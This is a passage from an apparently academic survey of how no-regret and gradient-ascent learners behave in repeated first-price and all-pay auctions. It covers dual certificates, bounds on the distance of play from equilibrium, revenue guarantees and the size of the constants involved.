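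The square makes the deviation non-linear, because the rule for replacing a bid depends on the mixed strategy the player is using. Time-averaged play $\sigma_T$ gives only the frequency of each combination of bids, so computing the gain also requires the mixed strategies from each round. The certificate condition must then hold for every profile of mixed strategies, as in the previous section.

The search began with simpler functions. With values of 5 and 3, one step of gradient ascent from some mixed strategies lowers the expected second-highest bid from 0.14 to 0.1393, so this bid does not rise steadily towards equilibrium. The length of bidder 1's payoff gradient and the players' total gain from their best deviations do not change steadily in one direction either.

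### Eliminating bids one at a time

The proof eliminates bidder 1's low bids in order, starting with 0. Let ℓ be the lowest bid that remains, and suppose that bidder 1 bids ℓ and everyone other than bidder 2 bids at most ℓ.

- If bidder 2 bids more than ℓ, bidder 1 loses the auction and gains from scattering to higher bids.
- If bidder 2 bids less than ℓ, bidder 2 loses and gains from bidding more. Bidder 1 may lose from scattering, so bidder 2's deviation gets a larger multiplier.
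- If bidder 2 also bids ℓ, only the cubic function guarantees a gain, which is of the order of the square of the probability that bidder 2 bids ℓ.

Bidder 2 must put probability at least 1/2 either on ℓ or on other bids, so the weighted gains sum to at least 1 whenever bidder 1 bids ℓ. This is a certificate with γ = 0 for the probability that bidder 1 bids ℓ.

The inequality for step ℓ holds only if bidder 1 never uses the bids eliminated earlier. To get a certificate for the whole game, we combine the functions from the successive steps. Let z be the probability that bidder 1 uses a bid from an earlier step, and let W bound how fast the total gain changes as the strategies change. Outside the reduced game, the inequality for step ℓ can fail by at most 2Wz. We already have a function whose gains are at least z, so we multiply it by 2W + 1 and add it to the new one. The gains from the resulting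 function are at least the probability of ℓ plus z everywhere.

Theorem 3.2 of the paper shows that this works in any finite game if each step's function extends to the full game and its derivative with respect to each eliminated action is zero whenever all the eliminated actions have probability zero. The quadratic and cubic functions meet this condition if we add the eliminated actions to S. The theorem goes beyond the usual elimination of dominated strategies, since in some games gradient ascent does not eliminate even strictly dominated actions.

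### What the bidders pay, and after how many rounds

If bidders 1 and 2 use gradient ascent with suitably decreasing step sizes, the average probability that bidder 1 bids less than $v_2-2$ vanishes. This holds whatever the other bidders do, as long as they bid below their values. In the limit, average revenue is therefore at least $v_2-2$, and average welfare (the average value of the item to its winner) is at least $v_1-2$. If $v_1\ge v_2+2$, bidder 1 wins almost all rounds with a bid of exactly $v_2$. If there are two bidders who both value the item at 100, the seller earns at least 98 on average in the limit, compared with 26.4 in the worst CCE of the continuous auction.

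When the top values are equal, the limit cannot be higher in general. If two bidders value the item at 10 and the rest value it at less than 8, both bidding 8 is a Nash equilibrium. Each earns 1 on average, and would also earn 1 by bidding 9 and winning for certain.

The paper states the theorem as a limit, but its proof implies a rate. The average probability of the eliminated bids is at most

$$\frac{C}{T}\sum_{i=1}^2\Big(\frac1{\eta_{i,T}}+\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_{i,t}\Big),$$

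which is of order $C/\sqrt T$ for step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. C depends on the number of bidders and the values, but not on T. It contains the product of the factors 2W + 1 from all the steps, so it grows exponentially with $v_2$. For two bidders with values of 10, the paper's estimates of W give a product of more than 10²⁸. The authors suspect that better coefficients could make C a polynomial in $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $v_1=v_2+1$, they also eliminate the bid $v_2-2$, but at a slower rate. There the cubic function only bounds the average squared probability of the bid by a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$, so the bound on the average probability itself is of order $T^{-1/4}$.

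### Comparison with mean-based algorithms

Earlier results on first-price auctions concern mean-based algorithms, which give a vanishing probability to any action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Follow the Leader, which always plays the action with the best past average, is mean-based, and so is Hedge with a suitable step size, but gradient ascent is not. Suppose one of two actions pays 0 and the other pays 1 for 10,000 rounds, and then the payoffs switch. With a step size of $1/\sqrt t$, gradient ascent moves all its probability to the newly better action within about 200 rounds, when a mean-based algorithm would still barely use that action because its average payoff is only 0.02.

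Mean-based bidders rely on past averages, which rules out the low-revenue CCEs. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example with two bidders who both value the item at 1. Both submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability, so the average price is 0.46. Each bidder earns 0.271 on average, and no fixed bid earns more. But against this distribution, always bidding 0.47 would earn 0.265, while always making any one of the four original bids would earn between 0.125 and 0.236. A mean-based bidder would therefore stop using any of the four. Using this kind of argument, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the play of two mean-based bidders with vanishing regret converges to a single distribution, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value. They do not prove that play converges. It did converge in their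 simulations with Hedge, though perhaps most slowly when the two values were equal.

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies convergence itself. Its proof also eliminates bids from the bottom up. Bidding 0 is worse than bidding 1, so bidders learn to avoid 0. Bidding 1 is then worse than bidding 2, and so on. The outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value, as the table shows.

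| Bidders with the highest value | Mean-based algorithms | Gradient ascent, quadratic functions | Gradient ascent, cubic functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Nash equilibrium in almost every round, and the mixed strategies converge | Nash equilibrium in almost every round | Revenue at least $v_1-2$ |
| Two | Nash equilibrium in almost every round, but the mixed strategies may keep changing | No guarantee on an evenly spaced grid | Revenue at least $v_1-2$ |
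| One | May not converge | No guarantee | Revenue $v_2$ if $v_1\ge v_2+2$, otherwise at least $v_2-2$ |

The counterexample with a single top bidder uses Follow the Leader, which can have high regret. Deng and colleagues give only experimental evidence for Hedge, and in their experiments the mixed strategies sometimes fail to converge.

Deng and colleagues do not know how fast mean-based bidders converge, and they cite other games in which similar algorithms need exponentially many rounds to eliminate all dominated strategies. For gradient ascent, the dependence on T is at least explicit, though C is enormous. All these theorems assume that each bidder's value stays the same in every round.

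## How are certificates built for auctions with private values?

In most repeated auctions, a bidder's value changes from one item to the next, and the other bidders do not know it. A bidder therefore has to learn a bidding function, which gives a bid for every possible value. In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler bound the distance between the bidding functions that learners use and the equilibrium. They study first-price auctions, and also all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid whether they win or not.

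Each of N bidders draws a value independently from the same distribution F, called the prior. With continuous values and bids, the first-price and all-pay auctions each have a single equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same increasing bidding function β. In the first-price auction, β(v) is the expected highest value among the other bidders, given that none of them has a value above v. In the all-pay auction, β(v) is that amount times the probability that v is the highest value. For two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bids are v/2 and v²/2.

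### Each value as a separate player

To apply the earlier definitions, Ahunbay and Bichler treat each pair of bidder and value as a separate player. For example, bidder 1 with value 0.3 and bidder 1 with value 0.4 each choose a bid, and each receives its expected payoff over the other bidders' values. An action profile then consists of one bidding function $\lambda_i$ for each bidder $i$.

A Bayesian CCE is a CCE of the larger game. It is a distribution σ over profiles λ of bidding functions such that, for every bidder i, value v and fixed bid b′,

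$$\mathbb E_{\lambda\sim\sigma}\Big[U_i(b',\lambda_{-i}\mid v)-U_i(\lambda\mid v)\Big]\le0,$$

where $U_i(\cdot\mid v)$ is bidder i's expected payoff at value v. A bidder may deviate to a different fixed bid for each value. Learners approach this set if their regret per round vanishes separately for every value.

### The largest distance from equilibrium

Suppose that values and bids lie on a grid. Ahunbay and Bichler maximise the average of

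$$c(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_vF(v)\big(\lambda_i(v)-\beta(v)\big)^2$$

over all Bayesian CCEs, where F(v) here is the probability of the grid value v. This target is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the bids and the equilibrium bids, that is, the mean squared amount by which the bids would have to move.

Using the squared distance from β(v) as the target avoids problems with two alternatives, because a bid one step of size 1/n away adds only 1/n² to it. The first alternative, the probability that a bidder departs from β, is simpler, but β(v) may not be on the grid. Even if it is, a bid one step away barely lowers the bidder's payoff, so low regret cannot rule it out. The second is the probability of bidding more than one step away from β(v), which Zhe Feng and colleagues had bounded for mean-based learners with uniform values, after a long phase of random bidding. But the permitted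 distance shrinks as the grid gets finer, and in Ahunbay and Bichler's computations this probability sometimes rises.

The programme has one unknown for every profile of bidding functions. For two bidders with 21 values and 21 bids, that is 21⁴², or more than 10⁵⁵ unknowns, with only 883 constraints. Ahunbay and Bichler replace σ with a table of 21⁴ = 194,481 entries that gives the probability of each pair of bids for each pair of values. They require that the distribution of bidder 1's bid not depend on bidder 2's value, because bidder 1 does not know that value, and they require the same for bidder 2.

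Every distribution over bidding functions produces such a table, but some tables do not come from any distribution. The maximum over tables is therefore at least as large as the true maximum, so it is still a valid upper bound. Optimising over only the tables that come from a distribution is NP-hard in general.

With two bidders, a desktop computer could solve this relaxed programme for up to 21 grid points. In the all-pay auction, the largest squared distance falls roughly as 1/n for every prior that Ahunbay and Bichler tried. In the first-price auction, it falls at roughly that rate when F is concave, meaning that higher values are never more likely than lower ones. For clearly non-concave priors, such as $F(v)=v^\alpha$ with α well above 1, the distance does not approach zero.

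The solution is simple when values are uniform on {0, 1/n, …, 1} and the allowed bids are {0, 1/(2n), …, 1/2}. For every n up to 22, in the Bayesian CCE furthest from equilibrium, both bidders bid 0 with probability 1/(2n + 3), and otherwise each bids half their value, which is the equilibrium bid. A bidder with a value of at least 2/n then earns exactly as much as they would by always bidding one step below the equilibrium bid, so any larger probability of bidding 0 would give that bidder a reason to deviate. At n = 20, both bid 0 in 2.3 per cent of rounds, and the squared distance from equilibrium is 0.002. For large n, this squared distance is about 1/(24n).

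### Why the finite dual solutions do not help

Proving a bound for every n requires a formula for the dual multipliers, but the solver's multipliers have no visible formula. At n = 20, with uniform values and bids on the same grid, they concentrate around the deviation "bid half your value" but spread irregularly over the neighbouring bids. The equilibrium bids fall between grid points differently for each n, and with uniform values even the largest distance follows one sequence for even n and another for odd n.

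Ahunbay and Bichler instead consider what the multipliers would be without this interference. Suppose a finite game has a single CCE, concentrated on one pure profile, and that profile is a strict equilibrium, so switching to any other action lowers a player's payoff. They prove that any dual solution with γ = 0 for the probability of leaving the profile then has a positive multiplier on exactly one deviation per player, which is to play the equilibrium action. Most grid auctions have more than one CCE, but the continuous auction has a unique equilibrium, and it is strict. Ahunbay and Bichler therefore look for a certificate for the continuous auction that uses only the deviation "bid β(v)". One function of the value then replaces the n² multipliers per bidder.

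### Deriving the multipliers

The calculation is easiest for a first-price auction with two bidders who use the same strictly increasing function λ. Describe a bidder by the quantile θ = F(v), which is the probability that the other bidder's value is lower, and write v(θ) for the value at that quantile. A bidder who follows λ wins with probability θ. A bidder who switches to β(θ) wins with the probability P(θ) for which λ(P(θ)) = β(θ). If w(θ) is the multiplier, the weighted gain of one bidder is

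$$G(\lambda)=\int_0^1w(\theta)\Big[P(\theta)\big(v(\theta)-\beta(\theta)\big)-\theta\big(v(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\big)\Big]d\theta.$$

For a certificate with γ = 0, the weighted gains of the two bidders must be at least the target for every λ. The calculus of variations gives the change in G when we change λ slightly, by δλ(θ) at each θ. When the rival bids more, P(θ) falls by δλ(P)/λ′(P), and when the bidder pays more after a win, the payoff from λ falls by θ δλ(θ). Hence

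$$\delta G=\int_0^1w\,\theta\,\delta\lambda(\theta)\,d\theta-\int_0^1w\,(v-\beta)\frac{\delta\lambda(P(\theta))}{\lambda'(P(\theta))}\,d\theta.$$

In the second integral, replace the variable θ with s = P(θ). Since λ(s) = β(θ), this turns dθ/λ′(s) into ds/β′(θ). The equilibrium bid also satisfies θβ′(θ) = v(θ) − β(θ), because at the best bid the extra payment from bidding more equals the value of winning more often. The factor (v − β)/β′ is therefore θ. Writing q(b) for the value of θw(θ) at the quantile whose equilibrium bid is b, we get

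$$\delta G=\int_0^1\Big[q\big(\beta(\theta)\big)-q\big(\lambda(\theta)\big)\Big]\,\delta\lambda(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose q decreases. Where λ is above β, the bracket is positive, so G grows as λ moves further up. Where λ is below β, G grows as λ moves further down. G is therefore smallest at the equilibrium, where it is zero. The choice q(b) = β(1) − b makes the bracket equal to λ − β, so

$$G(\lambda)=\frac12\int_0^1\big(\lambda(\theta)-\beta(\theta)\big)^2d\theta\quad\text{with}\quad w(\theta)=\frac{\beta(1)-\beta(\theta)}{\theta}.$$

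The weighted gains of the two bidders add up to exactly the squared distance. For example, if both bid a quarter of a uniformly distributed value instead of half, the squared distance is 1/48 and each bidder's weighted gain is 1/96. (For bids above β(1), the highest equilibrium bid, q is zero and G grows linearly instead of quadratically.)

Ahunbay and Bichler prove the result for N bidders, with a weight of $\theta^{N-2}$ on the squared distance, and for the all-pay auction, with different multipliers. If all bidders use the same bidding function, and the possible functions are bounded, differentiable, strictly increasing and zero at value zero, then the equilibrium is the only Bayesian CCE of either auction for every prior. Weak duality in infinite dimensions requires exchanging the order of two averages, one over bidding functions and one over values. They justify the exchange by showing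 that the combined integral is finite.

### Ties, and where concavity comes from

Learners on a grid don't use strictly increasing functions. Neighbouring values often submit the same bid, and ties break the certificate.

Suppose there are two bidders and F(v) = v², so that high values are more likely and β(v) = 2v/3. If both always bid 0, each wins half the time, and G is −1/9. If they instead bid a tiny amount that increases with the value, G is +1/9, which agrees with the formula. The results differ because bidders with low values win more often when everyone ties at 0 than under increasing bids, and the factor 1/θ in the multiplier gives their payoffs great weight.

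Ahunbay and Bichler fix this with the multiplier w = 1/v. Multiplying the value of winning by 1/v gives the probability of winning. A tie moves wins from high values to low ones within the tied group, but the group's total number of wins stays the same, so this part of G does not change. Payments have more weight at low values, so the tie can only increase G. A certificate that holds for strictly increasing functions therefore also holds for functions with flat parts.

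With the new multiplier, q(β(θ)) = θ/v(θ) in the first-price auction. This ratio must decrease in θ, so F(v)/v must fall as v rises, which strict concavity of F guarantees. In the all-pay auction, bidders pay their bids even when they lose, so the payment is not multiplied by θ. The same derivation then gives q(β(θ)) = w(θ) = 1/v(θ), which decreases for every prior.

The theorem covers symmetric, weakly increasing, continuously differentiable bidding functions whose bids are at most a fixed multiple of the value. Within this class, the equilibrium is the only Bayesian CCE of the all-pay auction if v(θ) is strictly increasing and differentiable, and the only one of the first-price auction if F is also strictly concave. Uniform values are a borderline case where F(v)/v is constant, so the certificate proves nothing, although the numerical distances do shrink.

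### Back to the grid

Ahunbay and Bichler now treat a Bayesian CCE of the grid auction as an approximate one of the continuous auction:

1. They extend each bidding function to all values by letting a value between two grid points bid like the grid point below it. Bidding functions become step functions.
2. A value between grid points may now have some regret, because the grid offers neither its exact value nor its preferred bid. This regret is at most e, the largest gap between neighbouring values plus the largest gap between neighbouring bids. It is also at most v, since a bidder cannot gain more than the item is worth.
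3. A step function need not be increasing. If we rearrange its bids in increasing order, both the squared distance and the weighted gain can fall, but the weighted gain falls by at least D times as much as the distance term, for a constant D that depends on the prior. It is therefore enough to check increasing functions.
4. Steep smooth functions approximate the steps, so the certificate of the continuous auction applies. It bounds the distance term from below with another constant C, which is the smallest rate at which q decreases.

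Weak duality then multiplies the regret of each value by its multiplier. For two bidders,

$$\text{mean squared distance}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\min\{C,D\}}\int_0^1\frac{\min\{v(\theta),e\}}{v(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The right side goes to zero as the grid gets finer. The theorem requires C and D to be positive. In the all-pay auction, this holds if the density of values is at most a multiple of 1/v². In the first-price auction, F(v)/v must fall fast enough, which it does if the second derivative of F is strictly negative. The grid need not be evenly spaced.

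The theorem also requires that in every round all bidders use the same bidding function. Self-play meets this condition. In Ahunbay and Bichler's algorithm, one learner runs Hedge separately for each value, draws a bid for each, and computes the payoffs as if the opponents were using the same bids. Bidders who learn independently can violate the condition, so the evidence for them is the numerical bounds, which do not assume a common bidding function.

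### What a finer grid buys

Consider an all-pay auction with two bidders, values and bids in steps of 1/n between 0 and 1, and the prior $F(v)=v^\alpha$. For α up to 1, the constant 1/min{C, D} is 1, and e = 2/n. The grid error is then

$$2e\,\big(1+\ln(1/e)\big)\ \text{ for }\alpha=1,\qquad 4\sqrt e-2e\ \text{ for }\alpha=\tfrac12.$$

In general it is of order $1/n^{\min(\alpha,1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. When α is small, many bidders have values near zero, where the multiplier 1/v is large.

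The error from learning is separate. Hedge keeps the regret of each value at or below $r=2\sqrt{\ln(n+1)/T}$ per round in expectation. If a bidder with value zero simply bids zero, the same certificate adds at most

$$2r\ln n\ \text{ for }\alpha=1,\qquad 2r\,(\sqrt n-1)\ \text{ for }\alpha=\tfrac12$$

to the bound. This term falls with T but grows with n, so refining the grid without adding rounds can make the bound worse. The table gives the grid error and the number of rounds after which the learning error is no larger.

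| n | Grid error, α = 1 | Rounds | Grid error, α = 1/2 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 41,000 | 0.526 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 6.3 million | 0.175 | 3.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0038 | 860 million | 0.056 | 460 million |

A tenfold finer grid cuts the error by a factor of about 7 with uniform values but only about 3 with α = 1/2. The errors are squared distances, so an error of 0.0038 still allows a typical bid to be 0.06 away from equilibrium, and equilibrium bids lie only between 0 and 0.5.

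Bidders who always bid 0 have a squared distance of 0.05 for α = 1 and 0.016 for α = 1/2. Even with unlimited rounds, the bound rules out this behaviour only from about n = 530 for α = 1 and n = 127,000 for α = 1/2. In the relaxed programme, distances shrank like 1/n at 21 grid points, so the bound is probably far from tight.

In the first-price auction, the bound for α = 1/2 is the same as in the table. As α approaches 1, the constant grows like 1/(1 − α). It is 9 for α = 0.9 and 99 for α = 0.99.

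### Pooling at low prices

When F is convex, the certificate fails because the only deviation it uses, switching to the equilibrium bid, is not profitable when all N bidders bid 0. At those bids, a bidder with value v wins with probability 1/N, pays nothing, and earns v/N on average. A bidder who switches to the equilibrium bid β(v) always wins but earns only v − β(v), which is at most v/N when F is convex. For example, with two bidders and F(v) = v², bidding 0 earns v/2 on average, while switching earns v/3.

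Bidding 0 all the time is not a Bayesian CCE, because a tiny bid would win every auction. Ahunbay and Bichler therefore mix it with the equilibrium strategy β. In their example with F(v) = v², the bidders use β in 99.9 per cent of rounds. In the remaining rounds, everyone with a value above 0.22 bids 0 and those with lower values bid optimally against this. A bidder who tries to exploit the zero bids with a low fixed bid loses too much in the other rounds to gain overall.

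A second example departs much further from equilibrium. Two bidders have values of 1 or 1.2 with equal probability. In every round they submit the same random bid, whatever their values, and the probability that it is at most b is

$$H(b)=\min\Big\{\frac{0.16}{1-b},\ \frac{0.32}{1.2-b},\ 1\Big\}.$$

The bid is 0 in 16 per cent of rounds and never exceeds 0.88. A bidder with value 1 earns 0.224 on average, while any fixed bid earns at most 0.16. A bidder with value 1.2 earns 0.324, while any fixed bid earns at most 0.32. The average price is 0.55, compared with 1.05 in equilibrium. Every deviation earns strictly less, so the construction still works under small changes to the prior. Ahunbay and Bichler use this to spread the two values into a continuous distribution with the same kind of pooling.

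They conclude that low external regret alone cannot exclude algorithmic collusion in first-price auctions. An algorithm that used only strictly increasing bidding functions would avoid the problem, but they do not know of one. Low swap regret for each value may also be enough. In their computations with up to 18 grid points, the largest distance over Bayesian correlated equilibria shrank for every prior they tested.

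### Gradient learners

Ahunbay and Bichler's examples are equilibria that a particular algorithm may or may not reach. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraints that gradient ascent satisfies. In a Bayesian semicoarse equilibrium, no bidder gains at any value from the scatter and exchange deviations of the previous section. If all bidders use gradient ascent on their expected payoffs, with a separate mixed strategy for each value, every limit of their average play is such an equilibrium. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the average gains from these deviations vanish at the rate $1/\sqrt T$. The proof assumes exact gradients, not estimates from individual auctions.

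With two bidders, the programme for the largest distance has about 45,000 variables at a grid step of 1/20 and about 180,000 at a step of 1/30. The larger programme took 11 minutes to solve. For F(v) = v², where ordinary Bayesian CCEs need not come close to equilibrium, the squared distance falls roughly like 1/(10n), to about 0.003 at n = 30. This evidence is numerical, and nobody has yet proved that the distance vanishes. The distance shrinks slowly when F is very convex or when the values are nearly known, which fits the failure of the quadratic deviations for two bidders with the same known value.

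On a grid of bids, the tie-breaking rule also affects convergence. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) studies two bidders who always choose the best bid against the other's past bids. Each has value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 otherwise, and may bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If ties are split evenly, the frequencies of past bids settle into a cycle. The share of 0.3 among the bids at value 1 swings between 29 and 71 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the symmetric equilibrium. Each loop ends after six times as many rounds as the one before, so the time average never converges. If tied bidders both earn nothing, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium of the modified auction, which in many cases is an approximate equilibrium of the original.

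### Bounds on the seller's revenue

Even where learners can stay far from equilibrium, the seller may be guaranteed some revenue. Zhang uses a weaker definition of Bayesian CCE, in which a bidder can deviate only to bidding the same amount at every value. Learners with low regret at each value also have low regret against any single bid, so Zhang's lower bounds on revenue apply to them.

When an item has the same uncertain value to every bidder, the guarantee rises with the number of bidders N. It is lower than the corresponding guarantee for correlated equilibria, but the gap closes at the rate (log N)/N. With private values, bidders can hold the price down while the bidder with the highest value still wins. Zhang shows that the common-value formula still gives a lower bound with the mean value replaced by the expected highest value. The bound also holds when values are correlated and, with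 a separate set of constraints for each bidder, when priors differ between bidders.

For bidders with low swap regret, Ipsen and Skoulakis prove a bound that depends on the second-highest value $v_2$. If bids are multiples of 1/k, any ε-CE gives the seller at least

$$v_2-\frac3k-O(\varepsilon k^2).$$

Earlier proofs that every exact CE yields revenue of about $v_2$ extend to approximate equilibria, but the factor on ε then grows like a power of k whose exponent increases with k. Ipsen and Skoulakis avoid this with their dual solution. They also construct an ε-CE whose revenue falls short by an amount proportional to ε. Some loss from regret is therefore unavoidable, but the example does not show that the factor k² is necessary. Their theorem assumes that each bidder's value is fixed. For values redrawn each round, they report only simulations, in which revenue converged faster than the theorem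 guarantees for fixed values.

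## How large can the constants be, and what do the bounds leave out?

Ipsen and Skoulakis's revenue bound multiplies regret by a factor of order k². The proof that gradient ascent eliminates low bids has a constant above 10²⁸ when two bidders value the item at 10. Better proofs may lower these numbers, but in some games every certificate has a huge constant, and in some infinite games no useful certificate exists.

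### When a certificate exists

By strong duality, a finite game has a certificate with γ = 0 for a non-negative c exactly when c has an average of 0 under every CCE.

A game can also have many CCEs, and then we may want to know how far average play is from the nearest one. Hart and Mas-Colell's compactness argument gives no rate for this, but a theorem by Alan Hoffman does. It bounds the distance from a point to the solutions of a system of linear inequalities by a constant times the largest violation. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, study a version for points that must lie in a given polyhedron, which here is the set of all probability distributions. Applied to the CCE conditions, it gives

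$$\operatorname{dist}(\sigma_T,\text{CCE})\le H\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the largest regret per round, or zero if that is negative, and H depends only on the game.

The constant H comes from duality. Let the distance between two distributions be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance from $\sigma_T$ to the set of CCEs is then the largest amount by which the average of some target c, with values between −1 and 1, is higher under $\sigma_T$ than under every CCE. Each target has a certificate with the best γ, so this excess is at most ε times the certificate constant. These constants have a common upper limit, because the conditions that hold with equality determine each vertex of the set of dual solutions, and there are finitely many combinations of conditions. For the two buttons that pay 1 and 0.99, H is 200. A player who always presses the worse one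 has a regret of 0.01 and is at the maximum distance of 2.

In infinite games, strong duality can fail. Suppose one player has infinitely many buttons. Button 0 pays 1, and button k pays 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Let c be 0 for button 0 and 1 for the others. Always pressing button 0 is the only CCE, so the largest average of c in a CCE is 0. But a player who always presses button k has a regret of 1/k per round, while c averages 1. Every certificate therefore has γ ≥ 1, which is no better than the bound we already have because c never exceeds 1.

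If the action sets are compact and the payoffs and c are continuous, γ can be arbitrarily close to the largest average of c over CCEs, but a certificate with γ equal to that average may not exist. For example, suppose a player chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns −x², and c = x. The only CCE is x = 0. A certificate with γ = 0 would need a multiplier λ with x ≤ λx² for every x, but any λ fails for small positive x. For any positive γ, the multiplier 1/(4γ) works. If regret per round is ε, the best choice is γ = √ε/2, which bounds the average of x by √ε. With regret per round of order $1/\sqrt T$, the bound shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$. If x must be a multiple of 1/n, a certificate with γ = 0 exists, but it needs a multiplier of n.

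### A chain of players

Suppose k players in a chain each choose a right or a wrong action. The wrong action always has payoff 0. The right action has payoff 1 if all earlier players choose their right actions, and −M otherwise. Player 1's right action always has payoff 1, so player 1 should choose it. Player 2 should then do the same, and so on down the chain. The two-by-two game with multipliers 3 and 1 has the same structure, with k = 2 and M = 2.

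Let c be 0 if everyone chooses the right action and 1 otherwise, and let $\lambda_j$ be the multiplier on player j's deviation "always choose right". Consider a profile in which player j is the first to choose wrong. Player j would gain 1 by switching, and every later player who also chooses wrong would lose M. In the worst case all the later players choose wrong, so a certificate with γ = 0 needs

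$$\lambda_j\ \ge\ 1+M\sum_{i>j}\lambda_i.$$

Working back from the last player, the smallest multipliers are 1, 1 + M, (1 + M)² and so on. The certificate constant is

$$\sum_{j=1}^k(1+M)^{k-j}=\frac{(1+M)^k-1}{M}.$$

For k = 10 and M = 2 it is 29,524.

No better certificate with γ = 0 exists, because some ε-CCE attains the bound. For each j, let players j to k all choose wrong while everyone before them chooses right, with probability $\varepsilon(1+M)^{j-1}$. The rest of the time, everyone chooses right. Player j's average gain from always choosing right is then

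$$\varepsilon(1+M)^{j-1}-M\sum_{i<j}\varepsilon(1+M)^{i-1}=\varepsilon,$$

and the probability that someone chooses wrong is exactly ε times the certificate constant. With ε = 1/29,524, the ten players never all choose right. Player 10 chooses wrong in every round but has almost no regret, because the right action would have earned 1 in two thirds of the rounds and lost 2 in the other third.

Low swap regret does not help, because every player has two actions. CEs and CCEs therefore coincide, and each player's average swap regret in this distribution is also ε.

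The constant is this large because the players' mistakes are correlated. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves that in an ε-Nash equilibrium with small enough ε, each player gives a total probability of at most 2Lε/Δ to actions that are eliminated by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. Here L is the number of rounds of deletion and Δ is the payoff gap in each round. For ten players in the chain, the bound is 20ε per player.

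If all ten players use Hedge, the bound exceeds 1 until about round 840 million. If they use multiplicative optimism, which keeps regret below a constant, the expected number of rounds in which at least one player chooses a wrong action stays below about 40 million.

### Whether algorithms get stuck

Low regret allows the bad distribution in the chain, but this doesn't show that a given algorithm reaches it. Under gradient ascent with a fixed step size η, once all earlier players choose right with certainty, the next player's probability of choosing right rises by η/2 per round, so that player also chooses right with certainty within 2/η rounds. With a step size of 0.01, ten players all choose right within about 2,000 rounds, wherever they start. The multipliers also define a Lyapunov function here, as Ahunbay proves for every game with a single pure CCE.

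Hedge is much slower in this game because it responds to total past payoffs. While some earlier player still chooses the wrong action, a player's right action can fall behind by M in each round, and recovering from each such round takes M later rounds. A player can therefore need about 1 + M times as long as the player before, so the total time grows roughly like $(1+M)^k$, as the certificate constant does.

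Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, prove a result of this kind for two players with K actions each. Higher-numbered actions have higher payoffs, but a player whose action is too far above the opponent's loses c. Repeatedly deleting dominated actions removes each player's lowest action in turn until only the pair (K, K) remains. But whenever ε is at least $c^{-(2K-2)}$, the game has an ε-CE that never uses this pair. For K = c = 10, this threshold is 10⁻¹⁸.

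Wu and colleagues also show that a family of real algorithms is slow. These algorithms choose actions according to accumulated payoffs, with step sizes that never increase. They include Hedge and a "lazy" gradient ascent that keeps an unprojected total and projects it only when choosing a strategy. If c is at least 3K², then with probability at least 1/4 one of the players has still not moved to the equilibrium action after $3^{K-2}$ rounds. In the paper's simulations, algorithms with low swap regret were still using the first few actions after 10⁸ rounds.

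### Small payoff gaps and slack

The multiplier of 1/δ for a dominated action grows without limit as the payoff gap δ closes, and a chain makes this worse. If the right action gains δ instead of 1, the constant becomes

$$\frac{(1+M/\delta)^k-1}{M}.$$

For ten players with M = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 8 × 10¹². At δ = 0, everyone choosing wrong is an equilibrium, so no certificate with γ = 0 exists. The multiplier also depends on the choice of target. If c is the payoff a player loses by pressing the worse of two buttons, instead of the probability of pressing it, the multiplier is 1 no matter how small the payoff gap between the buttons is.

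There is a simple test for when the constant must be small. Suppose that in some CCE $\bar\sigma$ every deviation loses at least s > 0 on average. Averaging the certificate condition over $\bar\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{\bar\sigma}[c]\le\gamma-s\sum_k\lambda_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\sum_k\lambda_k\le\frac{\gamma-\mathbb E_{\bar\sigma}[c]}{s}.$$

In Chicken, each driver earns 5 under Aumann's distribution over the three profiles without a crash, and a driver who instead always yields or always dares earns 14/3. So s = 5 − 14/3 = 1/3, and any certificate with γ = 1/5 for the probability of a crash has a constant of at most 3/5. The certificate we used has a constant of 2/5.

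This test does not help when γ = 0 and c is non-negative, because the inequality would make every multiplier zero. A certificate that average play approaches a single equilibrium can therefore exist only in games where no CCE has any slack, and this argument does not bound its constant.

### The cost of finding a certificate

The dual programme has one unknown for each player and action, plus γ, but one condition for each action profile. With 50 players and two actions each, there are more than 10¹⁵ conditions. An algorithm can sometimes solve such a programme without listing every condition, if it can quickly find one that a proposed certificate violates.

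Finding a violated condition is NP-hard in general. Suppose each node of an arbitrary graph is a player who chooses one of two sides, all payoffs are zero, and c is the number of edges whose ends are on different sides. Every distribution is then a CCE, so the smallest γ is the largest number of edges that any division of the nodes can cut, which is known to be NP-hard to compute.

Relaxations reduce the computation needed, but it can still be large. The relaxation that Ahunbay and Bichler use for auctions has on the order of $n^{2N}$ variables for N bidders and n grid points. At n = 21, going from two bidders to three raises the number of bid-and-value combinations from 194,481 to about 86 million.

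More flexible functions are harder to check. Checking that the gradient of a cubic function never points out of the strategy set involves deciding whether a quadratic form is non-negative for all non-negative inputs, which is co-NP-hard. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore do not fully describe the valid cubic functions. Their auction proof uses a subfamily they found by slightly changing quadratic functions.

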